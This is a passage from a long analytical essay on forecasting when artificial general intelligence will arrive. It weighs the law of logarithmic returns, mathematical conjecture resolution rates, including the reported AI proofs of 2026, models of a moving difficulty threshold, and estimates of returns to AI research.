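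The argument needs evidence for the logarithmic pattern in particular, because research productivity can fall without it. If the number of solved problems rose with the square root of effort, each researcher-year would still achieve less than the one before, but each doubling would solve 41% more problems than the last. A randomly chosen problem would then have about a 1% chance of being solved in the eleventh doubling and a 29% chance in the twentieth.

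### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt calls this pattern the law of logarithmic returns. It holds that in an area with many different problems, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same total benefit. He means "law" in the sense of Moore's law, as a good first approximation.

His derivation assumes that difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten and that a problem's value has little to do with its difficulty. It doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy. In one of his spreadsheet models, researchers work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas the law predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulties, the return falls by a factor of 1.9.

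The law has a consequence that people can check. If a field's resources grow exponentially, its total output should rise in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt offers several pieces of evidence:

- The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially.
- The number of drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending, a pattern that Bloom and colleagues also found.
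- When production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage.
- Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones.

The last finding makes the law harder to apply to a young field. Under a square-root relationship, the chance for a randomly chosen problem grows 32-fold over ten doublings. Cotton-Barratt himself expects the law to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and doubts that counting contributors measures progress well.

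*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) seems to support the straight line with a much larger body of data, but its index of knowledge could not have kept up exponential growth whatever scientists discovered. The paper covers citations among 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, a period in which the index rose almost linearly while the number of publications rose exponentially. The index is the difference between two measures of entropy, and the larger of these can't exceed the logarithm of the number of publications. When publications grow exponentially, that logarithm grows only linearly.

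### Counting successes

Some of this evidence is about separate successes, such as approved drugs, and some is about improvement along a scale, such as lower costs. Only counts of successes bear directly on the random-draw argument, which depends on what share of a field's problems researchers solve in each doubling of research effort. We can't tell from chip density figures whether a thousandfold rise came from ten breakthroughs or ten thousand.

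Cotton-Barratt infers breakthroughs from costs by assuming that their effects multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together reduce it to a quarter. If each doubling of effort yields the same number of similar breakthroughs, costs fall by the same percentage each time. He suggests that Moore's law also works this way. That may be right, but it assumes that equal percentage gains reflect equal numbers of breakthroughs, which is close to what step 3 of the argument about AGI already assumes.

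To estimate the chance of solving a problem, we need to count the problems people were trying to solve as well as the successes. If regulators approve 30 drugs a year, a particular medical goal might have a 10% chance of success if there are 300 such goals, or a 0.1% chance if there are 30,000. Mathematics is more useful here, because mathematicians publish their conjectures (statements they believe but can't yet prove) and others can see which remain open.

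### How long do conjectures stay open?

Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes data on mathematical conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to estimate waiting times when some waits haven't ended. The share of conjectures still open after a given time closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, however long it had been open.

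Davidson used mathematical conjectures as one of four comparison groups for estimating AGI's first-trial probability. He thought they had the best data of the four but were the least informative, because he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like developing AGI. Used alone, the conjectures' figure of 1 in 170 would have given a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials, instead of 4%.

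This conversion creates a mismatch because Davidson's method lowers the yearly chance of success after each failure, while in the conjecture data it stays the same. With one virtual success and a starting chance of 1 in 170, his method takes 169 years to reach a 50% chance of success, but half the conjectures were resolved within 117 years. Matching the 117 years would take a first-trial probability of 1 in 118, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

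The conjecture data can also be used to argue for the kind of constant chance per doubling that step 4 needs. If the yearly chance of a proof stayed the same while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, then each doubling of mathematical effort had the same chance of resolving an open conjecture. With 2% annual growth, effort doubles about every 35 years and the chance per doubling is 19%. With 4.3% growth, the chance per doubling is 9%.

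But the number of conjectures grew too. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had resolved 60. The rate at which new conjectures appeared grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. They used population growth as a rough and probably too low estimate of growth in the number of mathematicians. If the numbers of conjectures and mathematicians grew at the same rate, each open conjecture may have received about as much attention in 1990 as in 1890. Ajecture's steady yearly chance of being solved would then mean a steady chance per researcher-year spent on it, with no diminishing returns. Economists had the same dispute about whether extra researchers were spreading out over more products.

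The total number of proofs in this dataset doesn't fit the law of logarithmic returns either. The law predicts a straight line, but from 1850 to 2000 the total followed an exponential curve fairly well. That might be partly because Wikipedia covers recent mathematics better.

Hisano and Sornette could not rule out a constant 1% chance per year that a conjecture would be proved, which implies an average wait of 100 years, but they also could not show that this fitted better than three other kinds of curve. They concluded that the data were too sparse, and mathematics had changed too much, for a meaningful estimate of the true distribution. They also thought the list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had proved within a few years or decades, before the conjectures could become famous.

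Leaving out open problems causes the opposite error, making the typical wait look too short. In 2010, a *New Scientist* article used 18 solved problems and no unsolved ones to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP question, a central problem in computer science, by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which is what a 1% yearly rate gives for the whole period since the question was posed in 1971. Given that the question was still open in 2012, the same rate gives only an 11% chance that someone would settle it in the 12 years to 2024.

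Kang and colleagues studied 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long a conjecture took to prove. They saw this as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace. Their sample has the same flaw as the *New Scientist* one, since it leaves out every conjecture still open.

### The AI proofs of 2026

All these rates come from a period when people did nearly all the work. In 2026, AI systems began to solve prominent open problems in large numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

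On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. At the human rate of 1 in 170, a list of 4,000 conjectures would yield about 24 solutions a year, so the full solutions amounted to roughly a decade of progress published in one day. (The comparison is loose, because the problems on the two lists may differ in difficulty.)

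On 18 October, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, limits how strongly waves can stay focused over time. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article in Chinese, reports that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. A version of the new proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, followed the next day. The result also settled the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

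On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had verified every step. Only three months earlier, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result.

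Neither wait was unusual by human standards. With a half-life of 117 years, 37% of conjectures should last as long as the Riemann hypothesis did, and 19% should be solved within the 35 years that local smoothing took. It was surprising that so many old problems were solved within six months. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. At the human rate, the chance of solving at least one of the five remaining problems would have been about 3%, even over a full year.

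So many proofs at once suggest that the waiting times of different conjectures are far from independent. A new method can change the chances of solving many problems, and a single proof can settle several. A record of 144 conjectures therefore contains much less information about the future rate of solutions than 144 independent experiments would. In some ways it is closer to a single observation of how productive human mathematicians were during one period.

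The law of logarithmic returns is about resources rather than years, so these proofs don't necessarily refute it. Human effort can't have grown more than slightly in six months, so if only researcher-years count, the law failed badly. If computation counts too, total effort may have doubled many times. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computation. To test the law across this change, someone would have to decide how much computation equals one mathematician-year, and there is no obvious way to do that.

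But people may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis anyway. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

The October release also gives a rough test of Cotton-Barratt's assumption that value and difficulty are unrelated. The results included 90 problems (18%) from an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, compared with 9% of the 4,000 problems the model tried. At least for this model, the important problems were apparently no harder than the rest.

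Success rates for AI still depend heavily on which problems people count. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 45%, five times the October rate. In April, the mathematician Terence Tao had warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI's successes were scattered among many unreported failures.

### Is AGI a random draw?

Even a perfect record of AI's solved problems would give the chance of AGI only if AGI were like a problem picked at random from that record. We already know that AGI differs in one way, because it must come late in the order in which problems are solved, while a random problem could come anywhere. Under Davidson's definition, AGI can do virtually any cognitive task, so it can't arrive before AI systems can do nearly all the particular tasks in the record, such as translating documents or proving theorems.

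Requiring only a few of the other problems makes a large difference. Suppose AGI needs solutions to five of the 200 problems, and that these five are a random selection. Researchers still solve ten problems in every doubling, and each of the five has the same 5% chance as before. But the chance that they solve all five within the first ten doublings is only about 3%, and there is a 23% chance that the last of the five falls in the twentieth doubling. The field's record is the same as in the original example, yet AGI no longer has an equal chance in each doubling. (As with the model of several goals, this calculation treats the requirements as independent.)

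Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than any other, because that discovery would make the field's total benefit jump. For such cases, he recommends his model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, or a mixture of the two models. AGI could well be such a discovery. If it is, a forecaster who follows his advice has to reason from ignorance about one problem, and can use the record of other problems as supporting evidence at most.

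The way problems become famous also distorts the record. Suppose people remember only those of the 200 problems that were still unsolved after the first ten doublings. A historian would see no solutions before the last ten doublings and conclude that early success was impossible, although researchers had solved the other 100 problems in the first ten. This would make a new goal look harder than it is. AGI was already a prominent goal in 1956, before anyone had spent decades failing to reach it, so the fair comparison is with other goals that people considered important when they first set them, whatever happened afterwards.

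### What would a good comparison group look like?

A sound comparison group would be a list of ambitious technological goals, similar to AGI in scope, that researchers wrote down before anyone knew which would succeed. The list would have to include failed and abandoned goals, and record dates and cumulative research effort for each goal. Forecasters could then calculate what share of the remaining goals succeeded in each doubling of effort, and check whether that share stayed constant.

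The list would also have to be long. If 200 goals each had a 5% chance in the first doubling, about ten would succeed, give or take three by luck. With 11 goals, the most likely result would be no successes, whether the chance was 5% or 2%.

Davidson lists eleven ambitious technologies, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He acknowledges that he picked them from successful fields, and he tries to correct for this with a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance within a century. He mentions that one could instead collect data on how many researcher-years such goals usually take, but he doesn't do so. His reviewers suggested other comparison groups, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Several of those remain unachieved, so including them would at least add some failures to the list.

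Nobody seems to have assembled a suitable list for technology. The nearest equivalent is in mathematics, where Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, compiled 206 open conjectures and predicted how many would be resolved within three, five and ten years. The predictions apply Laplace's rule to the age of each conjecture, so older conjectures get lower chances. The table compares these predictions with the averages that the two constant yearly rates would give for the same list.

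| Rule | Resolved in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 90% range (Sempere) | 6–16 | 11–24 | 23–40 |
| 1 in 100 a year (Hisano and Sornette) | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 170 a year (Bergal) | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Because the list was fixed in advance, conjectures that stay open will count against the predictions. The three-year period ended in January 2026, before that year's run of AI proofs, and the five-year period ends in January 2028. Comparing the two results could show how much AI has changed the rate at which conjectures are solved. But Sempere recorded only how old each conjecture was, so the experiment can't measure the chance of a proof per doubling of effort. That would require estimating how much human work, and now computer work, has gone into each of the 206 conjectures.

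## What if the difficulty of AGI changes as understanding improves?

The models so far mostly treat a problem's difficulty as fixed, even when it is unknown. The AI proofs of 2026 are a reason to doubt this, since one new way of doing mathematics apparently made many old conjectures easier at once. If something similar happened with AGI, the difficulty threshold T (the technology level at which AGI becomes achievable) would change while researchers were still working on it.

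### What it means for the threshold to move

People can mean several things when they say that the threshold for AGI has moved. The simplest is that new methods have lowered what a task requires. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis showing that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. By the end of that period, a laboratory could reach the score with a computer that would have been far too slow at the start, so its actual chance of success had risen.

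Research can also show that a task is harder or easier than people believed. In 1966, Seymour Papert of MIT planned for a group of students to build a significant part of a computer vision system over one summer. Programs that could reliably recognize everyday objects took until the 2010s. Vision didn't become harder during those decades, and only people's estimate of its difficulty changed. Estimates can be wrong in the other direction too. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, and the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. (Hut was wrong partly because AlphaGo relied on methods that nobody had developed in 1997, so one event can involve both a corrected estimate and a lower requirement.)

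A new estimate of difficulty affects the chance of success only indirectly, through what people do in response. In 1966, a committee advising the American government gave a discouraging account of machine translation. Funding for the field then collapsed, and the field lost whatever progress that money would have bought.

Lastly, people can redefine the goal. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, wanted machines to use language, form concepts and solve kinds of problems that only people could solve at the time. Programs have been solving some such problems for decades. Davidson's definition is much stricter, since it covers virtually any cognitive task and adds a limit on cost. Switching from a loose definition to a strict one changes what counts as AGI, but it doesn't change the technology or the chance of reaching any particular level of it.

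Changing the definition of AGI can still distort a forecast, because forecasters learn from past failures. If people tighten the definition whenever a program is about to meet it, the record will contain only failures, and a forecaster who applies Davidson's method to it will conclude that AGI is very hard. Forecasters can avoid this by applying one definition to the whole record. Davidson also notes that his framework would treat a different goal, such as a chess grandmaster program or a superintelligent system, differently from AGI only if the forecaster changed the inputs, for example by choosing a new first-trial probability based on other comparison groups.

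### A requirement that falls steadily

A small extension of Davidson's model can represent new methods that keep lowering the requirement. As in his derivation, the technology level is A = kR^m, where R is cumulative research effort. Here it helps to measure R in multiples of the effort at the starting date, so that R begins at 1 and A begins at k. Now suppose the threshold falls as research accumulates:

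T = T₀ × R^(−s)

T₀ is the requirement at the start, and s is the number of times the requirement halves when R doubles. If s is 0, the threshold stays put. AGI arrives when A reaches T:

k × R^m = T₀ × R^(−s)

Multiplying both sides by R^s and dividing by k gives:

R^(m + s) = T₀/k

The right-hand side is the original gap between the technology people had and the technology they needed. When R doubles, the left-hand side grows by a factor of 2^(m + s). Each doubling of research effort therefore narrows the gap by m + s doublings, of which m come from better technology and s from a lower requirement.

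Suppose technology starts ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, short of the requirement, and m is 0.5. If the requirement stays fixed, R has to double 20 times, a millionfold increase. If the requirement falls as understanding improves, with s at 1.5, R has to double only five times, a 32-fold increase. At the 11% annual growth that Davidson estimated for AI research, 20 doublings would take about 133 years and five would take about 33.

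A forecaster who doesn't know the size of the gap might treat T₀ as equally likely to fall in any of the 40 doublings above the starting level. The table gives the results for m = 0.5.

| s | Gap closed by each doubling of R | Chance per doubling, from the start | Chance in the next doubling after ten failures | Doublings of R to cover the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 doublings | 1.25% | 1.4% | 80 |
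| 0.5 | 1 doubling | 2.5% | 3.3% | 40 |
| 1.5 | 2 doublings | 5% | 10% | 20 |

Judged from the start, every doubling of research effort has the same chance of success, whatever the value of s. After each failed doubling, the chance that the next one succeeds rises, as with any log-uniform prior. If we instead use Davidson's assumption that each 1% step has a constant chance of yielding AGI, and apply it to steps in closing the gap, the chance per doubling stays constant after failures. His formula still works, with m + s in place of m.

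So a moving threshold changes the chance per doubling, which is four times as high in the bottom row as in the top one, but it doesn't by itself refute the idea that the chance stays constant from one doubling to the next.

### What productivity data can't measure

Economists who study research productivity estimate m by comparing a technology's level with the effort that went into it, but their data contain no information about s. Two forecasters could agree that m is 0.5 and still disagree by a factor of four if one thinks the requirement for AGI is fixed and the other thinks it falls quickly.

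Estimating s is much easier for a goal that someone has already reached. In the ImageNet case, the 44-fold reduction is about 5.5 halvings. If AI research effort grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled over the same seven years, so s was about 5.5 for that score on that test. For AGI, nobody knows what the requirement was at any date, so nobody can calculate how fast it has fallen.

Whether a discovery counts toward m or s also depends on what A measures. If A is the computing power available to researchers, a better algorithm lowers the requirement and counts toward s. If A is the overall level of AI technology, including algorithms, the same discovery raises A and counts toward m. Counting it in both places would make progress look faster than it is. A forecaster could set s to zero by defining A so broadly that it includes everything useful researchers learn.

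That would simplify the algebra, but A would then be hard to measure, because there is no agreed scale for AI technology as a whole. We can estimate m if we measure A narrowly, but we would still lack a value for s. A broad enough measure would remove the need for s, but we have no data for estimating m on that measure.

### When the chance stops being constant

The chance per doubling stays constant only if the gap closes at a steady rate, and one large discovery would break that pattern. Suppose the requirement stays fixed for the first nine doublings of research effort, then a new method cuts it a thousandfold during the tenth. With m at 0.5, the tenth doubling closes the gap by about 10.5 doublings instead of 0.5. Someone who knew from the start that the discovery was coming would give that doubling about a 26% chance of producing AGI, and each of the others 1.25%.

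If AGI still doesn't arrive, the chance for the next doubling is 2%, compared with 1.4% without the discovery. The discovery matters mostly when it happens, because a thousandfold drop that doesn't produce AGI shows that the gap was very large.

Forecasters wouldn't know when such a discovery was coming. If each doubling of research effort had a 5% chance of bringing a thousandfold drop in difficulty, it would shrink the gap by about one doubling on average, and the chance of AGI per doubling would be about 2.5% as seen from the start. Big discoveries are therefore compatible with a constant forecast chance per doubling, even though the actual chance would vary, provided that they are equally likely in every doubling and nobody can predict them.

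A rising requirement, which the model represents with a negative s, is a more serious problem. If T rises more slowly than A, the gap still closes, but the chance per doubling is lower. With m at 0.5 and s at −0.25, the chance would be about 0.6%. If T rises as fast as A, the gap never shrinks. If T rises faster, the gap widens, and more research never produces AGI.

Under a fixed definition of AGI, new knowledge should lower the requirement, T, or leave it unchanged. T is set by the easiest route researchers know, and those who find a new route can still take the old one. But Davidson's definition compares programs with people, and better tools can improve people's performance. A translator with good software, for example, works faster and more cheaply than one without. If the standard is a person using the latest tools, it rises as those tools improve. Falling wages would also raise the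 standard by lowering the maximum a program may cost. Whether these effects count depends on how the forecaster reads "as well as a human, at no greater cost", and it would be sensible to settle that before forecasting.

Uncertainty about s can also make the chance per doubling vary. Suppose a forecaster thinks s is equally likely to be 0 or 1.5. As seen from the start, each of the first 20 doublings has about a 3.1% chance of producing AGI, the average of 1.25% if s is 0 and 5% if s is 1.5. If s is 1.5, AGI is certain to arrive by the end of those 20 doublings. Later doublings can produce AGI only if s is 0, so the chance for each of them falls to about 0.6%, half of 1.25%.

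### Choosing between old approaches and new ones

The m + s model doesn't include how researchers decide what to work on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives an economic model of that decision. One of its examples is a computer scientist trying to build AGI without knowing which architecture to use or how large the model needs to be.

The solver in Wu's model can spend resources at any time to come up with a new approach. Each approach is valid or flawed, and the solver can't tell which. Work on a valid approach succeeds after a random amount of time, which tends to be shorter if the problem is easy, but work on a flawed one never succeeds. The solver also doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, but its difficulty is the same for every approach.

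This makes failure ambiguous. A month without success might mean that the approach is flawed, which is a reason to try another, or that it is valid but the problem is hard, which is a reason to keep going.

A solver who knew how hard the problem was would do best to work on each approach for a set time and then abandon it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. The solver works on one approach for a while, then spends the same time on a second. If both fail, the solver divides effort between them for a further period before trying a third. As failures accumulate, the solver works longer on each approach before looking for another.

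In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes half a unit of time on average if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The solver spends 1.06 units on each of the first two approaches in turn, splits the next 0.13 between them, and then starts a third. The table shows what the solver should believe along the way, calculated from those settings. The success rate is the expected number of successes per unit of time at that moment.

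| Work so far, all without success | Chance the problem is hard | Chance the first approach is valid | Success rate on an old approach | Success rate on a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | – | 1.13 |
| 1.06 units on the first approach | 60% | 41% | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 1.06 units on each of two approaches | 69% | 43% | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the second approach fails, the solver's belief that the first one is valid rises from 41% to 43%. The failure makes the problem look harder, and on a hard problem even a valid approach would probably have failed so far. But a valid approach also works more slowly on a hard problem, so the first approach's success rate falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516. Wu notes that this rate always falls. The solver goes back to the first approach because the prospects of an untried one have fallen further.

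However, the immediate chance of success can rise sharply after a failure. The solver's success rate is 0.52 just before switching to the second approach and 1.05 just afterwards. It rises because the solver has stopped working on something that was probably flawed, not because the problem has changed or the solver has learned anything encouraging. In Davidson's framework, by contrast, every failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed.

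The solver's belief that the problem is easy can also recover. If the solver kept working only on the first approach, the chance that the problem was hard would rise from 50% to 60%, then fall to 53% after three units of time and to almost 50% after five. By then the solver would be nearly sure that the approach was flawed, and a flawed approach would have failed however easy the problem was. The failure would therefore be little evidence about the difficulty, and a new approach would look almost as promising as the first one did at the start.

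For this reason, the solver never stops trying new approaches if even the hard version of the problem is solvable, even if they wouldn't have started had they known the problem was hard. If the hard version is impossible, they eventually stop looking for new approaches. On the best plan, the solver's optimism only partly recovers, because they move on before the old approaches have been fully discredited. In the example, the chance that the problem is hard is 60% when the second approach begins and 69% when the third does.

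The history of neural networks looks a little like this. Interest in them fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, revived in the 1980s, faded again, and returned for good after a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Researchers went back to them partly because other approaches had failed, but also because much faster computers and much larger collections of images let neural networks do things they couldn't do before. Wu's model doesn't include this progress in A.

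Difficulty is also fixed in Wu's model, and the solver only updates an estimate of it. After many failures, the solver is nearly certain that the problem is hard, and each new approach is as likely to be valid as the last. The chance of success then becomes roughly constant per unit of effort, not per doubling. Later doublings have a higher chance of success because they contain more attempts.

Two changes to the model could bring its result closer to a constant chance per doubling. One is to let the difficulty range evenly over many factors of ten instead of taking just two values, which amounts to Cotton-Barratt's argument from ignorance. The other is to make later approaches less promising than earlier ones, much as ideas get harder to find in a mature field. Wu briefly considers a case like this, in which solvers can tell which approaches are more likely to be valid and try those first.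 But the chance per doubling would be constant only if the approaches got worse at a particular rate, and the model doesn't specify how fast they get worse.

Wu's results also cast doubt on counting researcher-years at all. Later in the paper, an investor funds an entrepreneur who bears the cost of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward. If that share is fixed, the entrepreneur tries fewer approaches than would be best for the two of them together. Two fields could therefore use the same number of researcher-years but have different chances of success because one kept working on the same few ideas.

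### Halpern's objection

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought it paid too little attention to changes over time. If AGI needs a sequence of three breakthroughs, he wrote, forecasters will have to recalculate the parameters after each one. The chance could also change if a government turned against AI research, or if one country attacked another to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern added that it is easy to think of such scenarios but much harder to be sure the list is complete.

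Suppose AGI requires three more breakthroughs, and researchers can make at most one in each doubling of effort, with a 10% chance of success each time. The chance of AGI in the next doubling is zero while two or three breakthroughs remain, then rises to 10% when only one is left. A forecaster who used a single average throughout would overestimate the chance at first and underestimate it at the last breakthrough.

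In his written reply, Davidson accepted that the report probably left out considerations nobody had thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective on AGI timelines, not a comprehensive analysis. He didn't respond directly to the point about three breakthroughs, but his sequential model, in which the steps towards AGI must come in order, is a partial answer. When the number of remaining steps is unknown, its forecasts are close to those of the simpler model.

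That answer works for someone isolated since 1956, whose yearly bulletins never mention a breakthrough, so they have nothing to recalculate. For anyone who follows AI research, Halpern is right, and the difference can be large. Davidson says he would be excited to see better versions of the sequential model, including ones with several alternative routes to AGI.

Halpern's larger complaint was that so much uncertainty was being reduced to a single probability. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but we should be much readier to change our estimate for the second coin. The same can happen with a moving threshold. With m at 0.5, a forecaster who is sure that s is 0.75 gives the first doubling a 3.1% chance of reaching AGI, and so does a forecaster who thinks 0 and 1.5 are equally likely.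 If new evidence showed that s was 1.5, the second forecaster would go up to 5%, while the first would have been wrong to rule that value out.

Halpern also preferred a different decision rule from the usual one of choosing the action with the highest expected value. His rule keeps several probability estimates separate, gives each a weight, and minimizes the worst weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

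Davidson's reply illustrates the difference with a decision about whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near under one of five equally weighted estimates and far away under the other four. The expected value of investing is therefore 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so the usual rule is not to invest. But the worst regret from investing is 1 and the worst regret from not investing is 2, so Halpern's rule is to invest. Davidson thought this worth exploring but said he had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis. The choice of decision rule affects what people should do about an uncertain threshold, but it doesn't help them locate the threshold.

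### What growth in the field reveals

As Davidson admits, his definitions of a trial don't count a surge of new researchers as evidence of past progress, and the omission could be important. Suppose that m + s is 2 and the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 40 doublings. Each doubling of research then has a 5% chance of being the one that reaches AGI, and the first five have a combined chance of 25%. Suppose also that a hiring boom is three times as likely if AGI is within those five doublings as if it isn't. After seeing a boom, the forecaster should raise the combined chance from 25% to 50%, and the chance for each of the five doublings from 5% to 10%. The boom would also make those doublings happen sooner.

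The factor of three is only an illustration, and the true factor may be much lower. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, and that boom ended in disappointment. Investors can be responding to profits from narrow products or copying one another.

A similar link affects the computing-power forecasts. Davidson says his scenario of a $100 billion training run by 2036 is plausible only if earlier investment produces promising and profitable results. Those results would be evidence about how far away AGI is, but the calculation treats the extra spending only as more trials.

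### Does a broad prior already allow for a moving threshold?

A forecaster who admits to great uncertainty may have already allowed for the threshold to move, which would make the discussion above unnecessary. Whether they have depends on what they are uncertain about.

If the prior is about the total research effort that AGI will take, it should already include the effort of finding better methods. For example, a forecast of between 1,000 and 1 billion researcher-years covers the whole project, however it gets done. If we read Davidson's probabilities the same way, the chance of a low total already includes cases where the requirement falls steadily, and a separate allowance would count them twice.

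Davidson's use of comparison groups has a similar effect. He bases his first-trial probability partly on how long other ambitious technologies took, and the people developing those technologies also found better methods along the way. His estimate therefore already includes an ordinary fall in the requirement for AGI. A forecaster would need to adjust it only if they had reason to think the requirement was falling unusually fast or slowly.

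A prior about the technology or computing power that AGI requires is different, because the forecaster may have today's methods in mind. Davidson's log-uniform prior for computing power gives each further factor of ten about a 4.5% chance of reaching AGI. In his scenario of a $100 million training run, the price of computation falls 100-fold by 2036 and spending on the largest run rises about 20-fold. Together these increase the computing power of the largest run about 2,000-fold, which gives a 15% chance of AGI. If better algorithms also cut the requirement 100-fold over the same period, the chance would be about 24%. This adjustment makes sense if the original range assumed the methods of 2020, but not if it already covered whatever methods people eventually use.

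Even a prior about total effort has to be updated after a relevant discovery. Before the discovery, the forecaster can average over the possibility that someone will make it. Keeping that average afterwards means ignoring evidence. A broad prior also doesn't keep a forecast valid if the definition of AGI changes, because uncertainty about one goal doesn't give the probability of reaching another.

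## Does AI research follow the pattern of mature fields?

Step 2 of the argument is that research productivity falls in AI as it has elsewhere. Davidson's isolated forecaster could only infer this by analogy with other fields. People who know what AI systems can do have more evidence, and economists have begun to estimate the returns to AI research from the field's own record.

AI research might not follow the pattern of mature fields, because AI in its current form is young and research productivity doesn't always fall from the start. In cancer research, it rose for about a decade first. AI research is also growing unusually fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put growth in the world's total research effort at under 5% a year, while leading AI companies have recently been doubling or tripling their staff every year. And unlike a better variety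 of wheat, AI systems can do some of the research that goes into their successors, and they already do.

### Returns to AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, even if chips are no faster. On one simple version of this measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

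They then divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to L × A^(φ − 1). When that rate holds steady, the effects of rising L and rising A must cancel:

growth of L = (1 − φ) × growth of A

Dividing the growth of A by the growth of L therefore gives 1/(1 − φ), which is the returns exponent m.

Cunningham and colleagues base the growth of A on an estimate that efficiency triples every year. They measure research effort as an average of human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also triples every year. The two growth rates are then equal, so m is 1, which means that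 each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency.

They give no range for m, but the growth estimates they cite imply a wide one. Those estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for everything that goes into a finished system.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | m if effort doubles every year | m if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
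| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

AI companies hold most of the data needed to narrow this range. Nobody outside knows how they divide their research budgets, and published headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for spending on AI systems that do research and treat it as small, but that assumption may no longer be safe. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold, m is lower than 1, unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

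The two growth rates also come from different periods. The threefold gain in efficiency comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, but the staff figures mostly cover the years since 2022. Economists usually infer algorithmic efficiency from whatever improvement extra computation doesn't explain, much as they infer total factor productivity, so the estimate also includes the effects of better training data.

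### Between chips and crops

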